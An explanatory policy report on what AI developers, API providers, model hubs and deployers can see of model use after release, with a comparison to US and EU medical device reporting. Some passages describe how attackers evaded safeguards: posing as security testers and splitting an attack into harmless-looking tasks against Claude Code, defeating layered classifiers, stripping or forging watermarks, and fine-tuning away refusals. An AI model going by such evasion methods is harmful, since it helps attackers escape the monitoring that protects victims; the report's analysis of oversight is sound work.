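# What AI developers owe after release when they cannot see how their models are used

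## Who handles an AI model after release, and what is asked of them?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. Everyone else must send requests to a company that has the file, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. A developer can therefore release a model either by selling access to it while keeping the file or by giving the file away.

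How much a developer can know about a model's use after release depends heavily on how it released the model. A developer that sells the model's answers may see every request, or only a billing record if another company does the selling. A developer that publishes the model file may see only a download count. Lawmakers, standards bodies and developers have nonetheless proposed duties after release to watch for misuse, report serious harm, warn customers and check who those customers are. It is unclear whether a company can carry out these duties for uses it never sees. Other industries have faced this problem. Medical device makers have long had duties concerning implants they will never see again, and exporters have had them for goods that have crossed a border.

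### One model, three routes

Z.ai, a Chinese company with roots in Tsinghua University, released the language model GLM-5 in early 2026. The model reaches users in several ways, and different parties handle it in each.

The simplest route is Z.ai's own API platform. A customer opens an account and sends prompts to servers under Z.ai's control, which makes Z.ai an API provider: a company that runs a model on servers it controls or rents and sells access without handing over the weights. Z.ai can turn a customer away, close an account, write to every account holder, or install a repaired model that reaches all of them at once. Often someone other than the customer types the prompts. For example, the customer may be a tutoring company whose pupils use the model through the company's own app. The company is then a deployer, an organisation that puts a model to use in its own product or work,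 and Z.ai deals with a single account even though thousands of pupils may use the model through it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes such firms as standing between AI systems and the public and strongly influencing how people understand and use a model.

Other customers rent GLM-5 from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS added the model to Bedrock, its service for models from many developers, on 18 March 2026 (*Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). These customers contract with AWS, which is their API provider. The terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allow AWS to question a customer about a suspected violation and to suspend one that does not reply. The developers of the models on Bedrock cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs those models.

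Z.ai had little say over such resale at first, because it had published GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the software. It has since taken back some control through a new clause in the licence for GLM-5.3, a later version. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause, which applies to any company that runs models as a service and whose group has revenue of more than 10 billion US dollars in any twelve months. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses the model commercially. This gives Z.ai a say over whether the largest clouds may resell the model, but does not let it see what their customers do with it.

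The remaining route begins at Hugging Face, a model hub, or site that hosts models uploaded by others for download. Here Z.ai acts as an open-weight developer, one that publishes a model's weights for anyone to take, run and alter. The hub's page for *GLM-5* showed 253,481 downloads in one month. After a download, several more parties may handle the model. Suppose a programmer fine-tunes the weights, training them further on a small set of medical examples. The programmer is a downstream modifier, and the result is a derivative model. A software firm builds the derivative into a product that suggests drug doses, and a clinic buys the product. The programmer, the firm and the clinic don't need accounts with Z.ai and have little reason to tell it anything.

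Z.ai can still publish a warning or a better version, and it can delete its own page. Hugging Face can remove the derivative from its site and suspend the person who uploaded it. Neither company can access the copy on the clinic's server.

| Party | Refuse or cut off access | Change the model | Warn | Remove a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API provider (Z.ai on its platform, AWS on Bedrock) | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, for all customers at once | Account holders | No need: customers never hold the file |
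| Open-weight developer (Z.ai on Hugging Face) | Before publication, or on paper through a licence | Only for those who adopt a new version | By public notice | From its own page |
| Model hub (Hugging Face) | Uploaders more easily than downloaders | No | On the model's page | From its own site |
| Downstream modifier | Only while it keeps the derivative to itself | Its own derivative | Those it supplies, and the public | Its own upload |
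| Deployer (the software firm, the clinic) | Its own users | Settings and filters; the weights if it holds them | Its users, and its supplier | Its own copy |

The rows describe positions, and one company often occupies several. Z.ai is both an API provider and an open-weight developer for the same model. Hugging Face offers files for download but also runs some models for its visitors, and for those models it can see and do what an API provider can. A model's size also affects who can observe its use. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and Z.ai's sample commands split it across eight processors, so many people who want to use the open version will probably rent it from a host that can observe them.

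Laws divide the chain slightly differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, takes its categories from the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and markets it "under its own name or trademark", while a deployer uses a system "under its authority" for something other than private purposes. By these definitions, the firm with the dosing product is a provider and the clinic is a deployer, though in ordinary usage both deploy the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a problem that these labels do not solve, which is that no actor in the chain has complete information. The developer knows the model best, users know best what they intend to do with it, and the deployers in between are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer whose work they adapt.

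### The duties in dispute

Six duties recur in laws, proposals and company promises.

- Monitoring is the collection of information about how people use a model and what goes wrong. Where a party organises this for a product already on sale, the usual name is post-market monitoring.
- Incident reporting means telling an authority, or a shared database, about a serious incident: an event involving a model that causes harm grave enough to trigger a legal or promised duty to report.
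- Warning means telling deployers about a flaw or a danger in time for them to do something about it.
- Customer vetting is checking who a customer is and what the model will be used for, before access begins or while it lasts.
- A usage policy is a developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses, in a contract, a licence or a separate notice, and the duty may extend from writing the list to enforcing it.
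- Correction or withdrawal means repairing a faulty model, or ceasing to supply it.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, July 2024) was an early attempt to divide this work. It came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry, universities and civil society, held with GitHub in April 2024. The paper lists fifteen measures to prevent, detect and respond to harm from open models, and who should carry out each one. It assigns monitoring primarily to model developers and application makers, with hubs and downstream modifiers in support. Developers, hubs and application makers should all set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. The paper makes hubs alone responsible for moderating uploaded models.

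Usage policies show how awkward the division can be. Srikumar and colleagues have the developer write the licence that forbids harmful uses, but they assign enforcement to hubs and application makers, which act on their own terms of service. They point out that typically only the rightsholder, or an agent acting for it, can enforce a licence. Hubs and application makers might therefore notice a breach that the developer is badly placed to see, but have no claim under the licence. They also observe that a hub's enforcement depends on logins, so it is better at governing people who upload models than people who download them.

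The chart of responsibilities is titled "Initial Workshop Consensus" and has question marks against several assignments, so it was never meant as a finished scheme. Its fifteen measures do not include customer vetting. By November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, had included it. The framework assigns this task to distribution platforms and deployers, but acknowledges that it is "not yet settled" who is responsible for harmful modifications.

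### When a duty is coherent

Some reasonable-sounding duties are impossible to fulfill. A duty is coherent for a given party if that party can detect the event that triggers the duty and perform the required act, and if others can check whether the party has failed.

Each condition can fail while the others hold.

- No detectable trigger: a law obliges Z.ai to report every serious incident within ten days of the event, and the clinic's product suggests a fatal dose without Z.ai ever hearing of it.
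- No possible act: a regulator orders Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, whose weights people have already downloaded.
- No checkable breach: a licence forbids fraud, and the licensee runs the model on a machine that nobody else can inspect.

The recall order is the easiest to imagine a government issuing. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows 442,064 downloads and no requirement to request access. Z.ai therefore has no list of who downloaded the model, and even with one it could not delete their copies. It could comply with a recall order that covered only its API, because it can switch the model off there. Whether a duty is coherent depends on which party it is assigned to, so each row of the table above has to be assessed separately.

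*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, contains an earlier version of this idea. It assigns a risk-management task to developers, or to those downstream of them, when they have information and capability "sufficient for constructive action", or substantially more of these than others in the chain. This roughly covers the first two conditions but omits the third. The test is looser in that a party could be given a task merely because everyone else is worse placed, even if it has little information itself. But the guidelines also count the opportunity to develop a capability, which makes them stricter, since a company could not avoid the task by declining to build a tool it was able to build.

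The three conditions test a duty as it is worded, so changing its trigger, the party it binds or when it applies may make an incoherent duty workable. A critic might say that the conditions are too kind to open-weight developers, because they excuse developers who gave up control of their models, and the ability to see how they are used, by publishing them. That objection has force against anyone who rejects an incoherent duty without considering whether it could be reworded.

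### Four designs of duty

The dosing product shows how much the wording of a duty matters. Under a duty to report what it knows, Z.ai would have to report the fatal dose within ten days of learning about it. Lawyers and regulators can call this an awareness trigger, because the duty starts when a party learns of an event, not when it happens. Any party in the chain can comply, including one that sees almost nothing. The weakness is that a company has little to report if it learns of few events, as is likely when it has no address for complaints.

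A duty to find out goes further, because it requires a search whether or not anything has happened. An API provider can run automated checks over the traffic on its servers. An open-weight developer has to look elsewhere, and Srikumar and colleagues suggest public forums and social media, along with a clear channel for complaints. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) recommended only that developers of open models built for narrow purposes consider "lightweight" monitoring of public feedback, and did not make this part of the minimum practice. An inspector can verify that a company has such a process, but the process may not find much. People discuss broken safeguards in public, but someone who is committing fraud successfully is unlikely to post about it.

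A duty not to avoid knowing forbids a company from deliberately keeping itself ignorant, for example by closing its mailbox for abuse reports or deleting records so that it has nothing to report. The duty is needed because companies partly choose how much they can see. On Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models for up to 30 days, while for most OpenAI models it keeps only what an automated classifier flags. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the API provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. AWS is in the same technical position in all these cases, but the records it can review later depend on the agreement. A hospital may have very good reasons to demand that nobody store its patients' data. The duty is hard to enforce because nobody can tell from an empty log whether it was emptied for privacy or for convenience.

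Under the last design, the developer must act before release, while it alone has the model file. It can then test the model, withhold it or widen access gradually, and an outsider can ask for the test results. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually, first to vetted security partners who examined it, then more widely and through the API, and finally as weights. All three conditions of a coherent duty can hold here, even if the developer cannot see how the model is used after release.

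The drawback is that the developer has to rely on prediction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular setting. The fault in the dosing product, for instance, may lie in medical examples that the programmer added months after Z.ai's last test. If so, the programmer would have been the first party able to find it, followed by the software firm and the clinic.

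## What can each party see of how a model is used?

A full picture of a model's use would combine three kinds of information, which different parties hold. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes them: which products contain the model, what people do with those products, and the effects on people and society. The company that runs the model usually holds the first kind, and the maker of the application holds the second. Neither necessarily holds the third, which may have to come from incident reports or surveys of the people affected. For the dosing product, a cloud company would know that a medical software firm rents its computers, the software firm might know what a nurse typed and what dose came back, and only the clinic would know what happened to the patient.

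### What an API provider records

An API provider's servers have to process each prompt to answer it, so the provider normally has access to each prompt and response for at least a moment. What it can find out later depends on what it stores and how it searches. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. A provider also has business records, such as who opened an account, who pays for it and how many requests it sends.

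Staff cannot read all of this text, so providers rely on classifiers, which are models that score text for signs of a forbidden use. A provider can run a classifier on a prompt before the main model answers, on the answer before the customer receives it, or on stored logs later. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes monitoring the model's internal computations and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A high score may block the answer, alert a human reviewer or count against the account.

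The provider has to decide what counts as a high score. A low threshold catches more real abuse, but reviewers will then spend much of their time on harmless requests such as chemistry homework. Bengio and colleagues point out that skilled attackers can also get past several layers of checks by designing a separate attack for each layer.

A classifier finds only the kinds of abuse that someone has built it to find. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio that looks for patterns nobody has specified in advance. A model first records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups conversations with similar attributes, and a model instructed to leave out personal details writes a short description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few users. Analysts can then study the descriptions without opening the conversations. Anthropic used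 Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search rankings, a pattern that broke its rules even though no single conversation did.

OpenAI used a related method for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Its researchers used classifiers to sort a large sample of messages without anyone needing to read them, and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it gives no information about business and API customers, such as the tutoring company.

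Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concludes from such work that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. That seems right for broad patterns, but less so for individual cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists the limits that Clio's developers acknowledged. Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended, and its results may not hold for other AI systems with different users. Protecting users' privacy more strongly also makes a summary less detailed, and so less useful to an investigator who needs to find a particular user.

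OpenAI and Anthropic both let a business customer attach an identifier for the end user to each request, which helps the provider tell apart the people behind one account. The customer can create the identifier by putting the person's username or email address through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters, and the string is hard to turn back into the original. If one pupil in the tutoring app keeps asking for malware, the provider can tell that the requests come from a single person without learning the pupil's name, and it can ask the customer to deal with that pupil instead of cutting off everyone. The method works only if the customer sends the identifiers, and a pupil who opens a second account with the app will look like a new person.

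Providers' threat reports show some of what their monitoring catches. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Three months later it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them and notified the victims. An open-weight developer could not have done any of this for a model running on the attackers' own machines.

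However, threat reports are weak evidence about how well a provider monitors use overall, because they contain only the cases that the provider noticed. A rise in reported cases could mean more abuse or better detection. The Partnership on AI found that providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

### Where the provider's view ends

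The espionage case also shows how little a prompt may reveal about the person who wrote it. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A genuine security tester might have sent very similar text. Someone who wants to hide a project more thoroughly can split it between several providers, so that each sees only its own part.

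A provider sees even less of the consequences. Suppose the dosing firm had used Z.ai's API instead of a downloaded derivative. Z.ai's log would then contain a question about a drug and an answer giving a dose. The log would be the same whether the nurse gave that dose, she noticed the mistake and didn't give it, or the question came from a student doing an exercise. Z.ai would learn of a death only if the firm passed on a complaint from the clinic or the press reported the case.

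Deployers have reasons not to pass this information on. Pratt and Tanjaya found in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that application makers generate data about use but may be unable to share it because of privacy restrictions and worries about competitors. Stein and colleagues write that users and application makers also often expect privacy from the company that runs the model. A provider that asked the tutoring company detailed questions about its pupils could lose that customer to a provider that did not.

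The deployer is better informed in several respects. It knows what instructions it has given the model, which tools and databases it has connected, and what its users complain about. A deployer such as the clinic may also meet the people whom the model affects. But it sees only its own users' activity, and not always all of it. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described staff who have an approved AI tool at work but still ask some questions through a personal account elsewhere. Their employer has no record of those conversations, and the provider, which does, may not know that they concern the employer's business.

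### Zero data retention

Some customers want zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The provider can still process a prompt and run a classifier over it as it passes, but it cannot examine the prompt later. If it discovers a new kind of attack in June, it cannot search May's traffic for earlier examples. A reviewer who receives an alert may have the classifier's score but not the conversation behind it. A tool such as Clio, which compares many conversations, can work only if it runs before they are discarded.

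The name "zero data retention" is slightly misleading, because the terms contain exceptions. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store prompts and outputs when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI offers zero data retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which keep customers' content out of the abuse logs. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either one and must accept additional requirements.

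The rules for the most capable models changed during 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its other Mythos-class models with a requirement that it keep customers' data for 30 days, which in effect ruled out zero data retention. Business customers objected, and less than three months after the launch Anthropic relaxed the requirement, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still requires 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises zero data retention. A large customer may therefore get an exemption but cannot assume that it has one.

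Both companies have looked for a compromise. Anthropic announced a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers that refuse to let Anthropic retain their records would keep them on their own servers or with certain cloud companies, so that some record would survive for an investigation. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Either arrangement could preserve much of the value of a log that the provider can search at any time, but neither fully replaces one.

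### Resale and private installations

When a cloud company resells a model, it gets most of the information about how the model is used, as AWS does on Bedrock. Stein and colleagues give another example, Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts on its Azure servers. A developer that earns a share of the sales can estimate from its income how much customers use the model, but not what they use it for. Z.ai may not be able to estimate even how much GLM-5 is used, because cloud companies can resell it without paying Z.ai.

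A contract can give the developer some influence over the records. Anthropic applies its data policies for its most capable models everywhere they are available, including on other companies' clouds. This makes a record of a suspicious exchange more likely to exist, but it does not determine who may read it. The developer may still need the cloud company's help to identify the customer who sent a prompt, and a customer suspended from one cloud can try another.

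The provider sees least when the model runs on the customer's own premises. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, including "air-gapped" ones, which have no connection to outside networks. The US military has run Claude on classified networks. An air-gapped installation can keep thorough logs, but the provider sees them only if the customer agrees to hand them over, which secrecy laws may forbid. The question of how to monitor a system in such an environment came up in the NIST workshops, and Rao and colleagues list it among the barriers to monitoring without answering it.

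A company that supplies a model in this way may know as little about its daily use as an open-weight developer does. Unlike that developer, the company has a named customer and a contract, so it can ask for periodic reports or refuse to deliver the next version.

### Why nobody can watch open weights from one place

A person can run a downloaded model without contacting its developer, and the program that runs the weights can come from somebody else. A developer could add a reporting function to its own program, but users could remove the function or use a different program.

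Some organisations can still see how open models are used. Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of host: a cloud company that offers an open model as a service, an application maker that runs the model on rented servers, and a person or company with its own hardware. In the first two cases, some organisation receives the usage data. In the third, the hosts are small and scattered, so collecting information from them at scale would be difficult. Many users of GLM-5 probably rent it, so hosts should have records of a fair amount of its use. But Z.ai has no contract with most of these hosts that would let it ask for the records, and each host has only a fraction of them.

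An open-weight developer must therefore rely on indirect signals. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers were tracking the use of open models or sharing what they found. The Partnership on AI revisited the subject in 2026 and found that existing guidance on reporting the effects of open models was hard to put into practice, so developers reported less.

Download counts are the easiest signal to get but among the hardest to interpret. Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for certain files. An automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and serve a million people. Users can also get copies from each other or from another site. GLM-5's monthly download figure shows a lot of interest in the model, but it doesn't measure how many people used it or how often.

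A developer can learn more about what people want from a model by looking at its public derivatives. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name the model it came from, and the site uses these declarations to build a family tree. A developer can search the tree for versions that give medical advice, for example, or that no longer refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found many open models whose makers had fine-tuned them for harmful tasks or disabled their safeguards. The tree leaves out derivatives that their makers keep private, and it depends on uploaders being honest about the rest. If the programmer in the earlier example gave the medical derivative directly to the software firm, Z.ai would not find it in the tree.

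Security researchers can also scan the internet for computers that respond as model servers. Many people run open models with a program called Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners open it to the internet, often by mistake. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. A scan can reveal which models a server offers, but not what anyone asks them. A developer can use this information to learn that an old version with a known flaw is still in circulation. Scans miss every server behind a working firewall, which should include most of those that businesses run carefully.

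### Watermarks and fingerprints

Other techniques help identify the model behind a product or a piece of text. The simplest that Bengio and colleagues describe is to train a model to give its name and version when asked who it is. This helps with honest users, but someone who modifies the model downstream can easily train it to give a different name.

A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights by slightly adjusting some of the parameters so that a secret calculation on them produces a pattern very unlikely to occur by chance. Later the developer can repeat the calculation on a suspicious file and look for the pattern. This requires a copy of the file, so it doesn't work on a product that offers only an API or an app. For those products, the developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later ask the product that question. Further training may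 weaken either kind of mark.

Researchers are also working on ways to trace models that contain no watermark. They compare two models and estimate whether one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Such a test could reveal that an uploader had misstated a model's origin.

The program that runs a text model can watermark the output by making the model choose certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader will not notice, but a detector that counts those words can recognise a long enough passage. Anyone who runs an open model controls that program and can switch the watermark off. Even when the watermark is left on, fairly simple changes to the output can remove, degrade or forge it, as Bengio and colleagues note. Forgery is a particular problem if a duty to report or to pay depends on whose model produced something, because a forged watermark could put the blame on the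 wrong developer.

All of these techniques are used after somebody has found a suspicious model or text. They may then show that it came from GLM-5, which would help Z.ai decide whether it has a fault to repair. They do not identify the person who ran the model or reveal what else that person did with it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that very broad tracking could become surveillance of legitimate research. Fingerprints are therefore more useful for investigating a known incident than for monitoring.

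### What a model hub sees

A hub sees a good deal about how models are supplied. It has the model files, the uploader's account, the description on the model's page, the declared parent model and the download count. If the uploader makes people request access, the hub can also record who asked. Because a hub often has both a derivative and its supposed parent, it is better placed than most parties to run the comparison tests described above. It could also run uploaded models to see how they behave, although testing every upload would be expensive.

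The hub cannot see what happens to a file after the download. A model's name and description may make its use seem more or less harmful than it is. For example, a fraud operation may use a model with a harmless description.

A downstream modifier, such as the programmer who fine-tuned GLM-5 on medical examples, knows which data went into the training and what the derivative was for. Z.ai and the hub may be unable to reconstruct this from the file. But once the programmer gives the derivative away, tracking its use is as hard for them as tracking the use of GLM-5 is for Z.ai.

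### How much do companies track and publish?

It is harder to establish how much of the available information companies actually use. Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest recent attempt to find out what practitioners think. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

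Rao and colleagues identify "minimal tracking of terms of service violations" as one gap, but their support for this is thin. Attendees said that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things, and that many organisations do not monitor for it. Rao and colleagues also cite a paper whose author found little public information about how developers respond when someone breaks their rules. Neither source has figures for what share of companies monitor for violations or how many violations they miss. The finding is plausible, but it is better treated as a complaint from people who know the field than as a measurement.

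The report also lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring. Attendees called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This claim is better supported, because it follows from how people obtain and run the models and several of the papers under review make the same point. Rao and colleagues record that the workshops left open who should do the monitoring.

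*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the main source of numbers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. On average the companies satisfied 43% of the indicators on post-deployment monitoring, 29% of those on impact and 25% of those on usage data. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, did not respond to an invitation to take part and has no score.

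These figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may watch its traffic closely without publishing anything about it. The seven monitoring indicators include whether a company rewards people who find flaws, discloses incidents of misuse and gives users a way to send feedback, but none measures how much abuse the company detects.

Companies' scores do not track how much they can see of their models' use. Google, which runs its Gemini models on its own servers, scored zero on usage data, while IBM, which publishes the weights of its flagship model, scored 80%. One possible reason is that Wan and colleagues now generally give credit to a company that says it lacks information and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, both disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. On monitoring,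 the five companies with open flagship models averaged 40% and the eight with closed ones about 45%. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in this part of the index to the companies' own choices, and the small difference between open and closed developers fits that view.

The average score for downstream impact rose from 15% in 2024 to 29%, but the rise may reflect different questions rather than progress. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index in between, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, and only one of those 9 is about impact.

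Other reviews agree that information about harm is the scarcest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes downstream impacts among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommends a system for reporting harmful events. The Partnership on AI's 2026 review of 13 organisations and more than 150 documents found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

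### Visibility by party

The table below shows what a party can see from each position alone. A company in several positions, such as Z.ai or Hugging Face, can see what is visible from all of them.

| Party | Sees directly | Can learn indirectly | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| API provider on standard terms | Prompts, answers, account and payment records, classifier alerts | Patterns across accounts; separate end users, if the deployer sends identifiers; harm, if somebody reports it | What people do with the answers; their real purpose; often, who they are |
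| API provider under zero data retention | Prompts and answers during processing; some classifier results afterwards | Past use, from those results and from what customers report | Most past prompts and answers |
| Developer whose model a cloud company resells | Its income from sales, if any | Whatever the cloud company or its customers pass on | Prompts, answers and customers' identities, unless a contract provides for them |
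| Supplier of a model on the customer's premises | The customer's identity and the contract | Logs and reports that the customer agrees to share | Daily use |
| Open-weight developer | Download counts, public comments, complaints sent to it | Public derivatives, exposed servers, the origin of a suspicious model | Prompts, users and private derivatives; harm that nobody reports |
| Model hub | Files, uploaders, download counts, declared parent models, access requests | Undeclared parent models, by comparing files; misuse, through complaints | Any use after download |
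| Downstream modifier | Its training data, its tests and its own purpose | Feedback from those it supplies | Use of the copies it has given away |
| Deployer | Its own settings and tools, its users' complaints and, if it keeps them, their prompts and answers | Harm, through complaints or contact with the people affected | How other deployers use the model; its own staff's use of personal accounts |

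## How do medical device makers learn of harm they do not witness?

A company that makes pacemakers rarely meets the people who wear them. Surgeons implant the devices, hospitals keep the records, and a patient whose pacemaker fails goes to a doctor rather than the manufacturer. Under American and European law, the manufacturer is still expected to find out about the failure. Some rules set up passive reporting, in which a manufacturer waits for news of a harmful event and passes it on to a regulator. Others require active surveillance, in which the manufacturer collects information even if nobody has complained.

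### Who reports in the United States

The main US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). They apply to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics but not doctors' offices. Reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer. Distributors that only pass devices along must keep records of complaints but do not have to report them.

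| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
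| Manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 work days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction that hurt nobody is still reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

All these deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event, and the rules define awareness broadly. A manufacturer generally becomes aware when any of its employees has information that reasonably suggests such an event, so a repair technician's knowledge counts as the company's. The information can come from any source, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* lists hospitals, individuals and the medical literature as examples. A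 manufacturer may also discover from a trend in its own data that it needs to act, which starts the five-day deadline under a separate rule in the Code.

The FDA can learn of a serious injury about six weeks after the hospital does, even if the hospital and the manufacturer both follow the rules. The hospital has ten work days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires device manufacturers to report information "reasonably known" to them, which includes anything they could get by contacting the hospital or testing the device. This reduces the incentive to avoid learning the details, which manufacturers would have if their duty to report depended only on what they already knew. They must also investigate each event and, if a report is incomplete, explain what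 is missing and how they tried to find out.

Manufacturers must keep records even of complaints that do not amount to a reportable event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of records*, a manufacturer must document how it reviewed any complaint that a device may have failed to meet its specifications. It can skip the investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. FDA staff may inspect and copy a manufacturer's files on possible reportable events, which helps them discover whether it ignored a complaint, but not whether there were problems that nobody complained about.

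A manufacturer can report harm without admitting that its device caused it. This removes one reason to withhold a report, though reporting may still damage the manufacturer's reputation.

### Finding the devices again

To act on a report, a manufacturer must be able to reach the other devices with the same fault. *General Provisions*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes a correction, which repairs, adjusts or relabels a device where it is used, from a removal, which takes the device somewhere else. A software update installed in a hospital would be a correction. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes a recall as a voluntary action by manufacturers and distributors.

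*Reports of corrections and removals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health. The report must list everyone who received the device, at home or abroad, with dates and quantities. To produce that list, the manufacturer must have kept good sales records from the start.

The FDA can order manufacturers to track every unit of some devices through to the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Tracking Requirements* allow this for devices whose failure would probably have serious health consequences, implants that stay in the body for more than a year, and life-supporting devices used outside hospitals and similar facilities. Distributors must tell the manufacturer when they receive a tracked device. A hospital that implants one must send the manufacturer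 the patient's name and address, unless the patient refuses. If the FDA asks for the details of patients who received the device, the manufacturer normally has ten working days to provide them.

The manufacturer can hire another company to run the tracking but remains legally responsible for it. The manufacturer must audit the system at least every six months for the first three years and once a year after that. If a distributor fails to send its data, the manufacturer has to press it to comply and then, if necessary, report it to the FDA. The manufacturer doesn't need to observe what happens in the hospital, because the hospital has its own legal duty to send the information.

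### Active surveillance

Tracking shows where a device is, but not how well it works. The FDA can therefore order a manufacturer to study certain devices once they are on the market. According to FDA guidance, it can issue the order when it first allows the device to be sold or at any time afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* for these studies describes them as "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection and analysis of data. The criteria for ordering a study are close to those for tracking, but also include devices that many children are likely to use. A manufacturer might follow a group of patients from the day of the operation and record every failure, which can show how often a known problem occurs.

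The original text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires every device manufacturer to write a surveillance plan and actively gather data on the quality, performance and safety of each device throughout its life. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The regulation remains in force with amendments, and its current consolidated version is dated 19 July 2026.

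For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must also write periodic safety reports and update them at least every one or two years, depending on the risk class. These reports include sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and who they are, and, where practicable, how often they use it.

The deadlines for reporting individual incidents are shorter than in the United States. A manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if there was a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. These are outer limits, and the manufacturer should normally report as soon as it finds that a causal link between the device and the incident is reasonably possible. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

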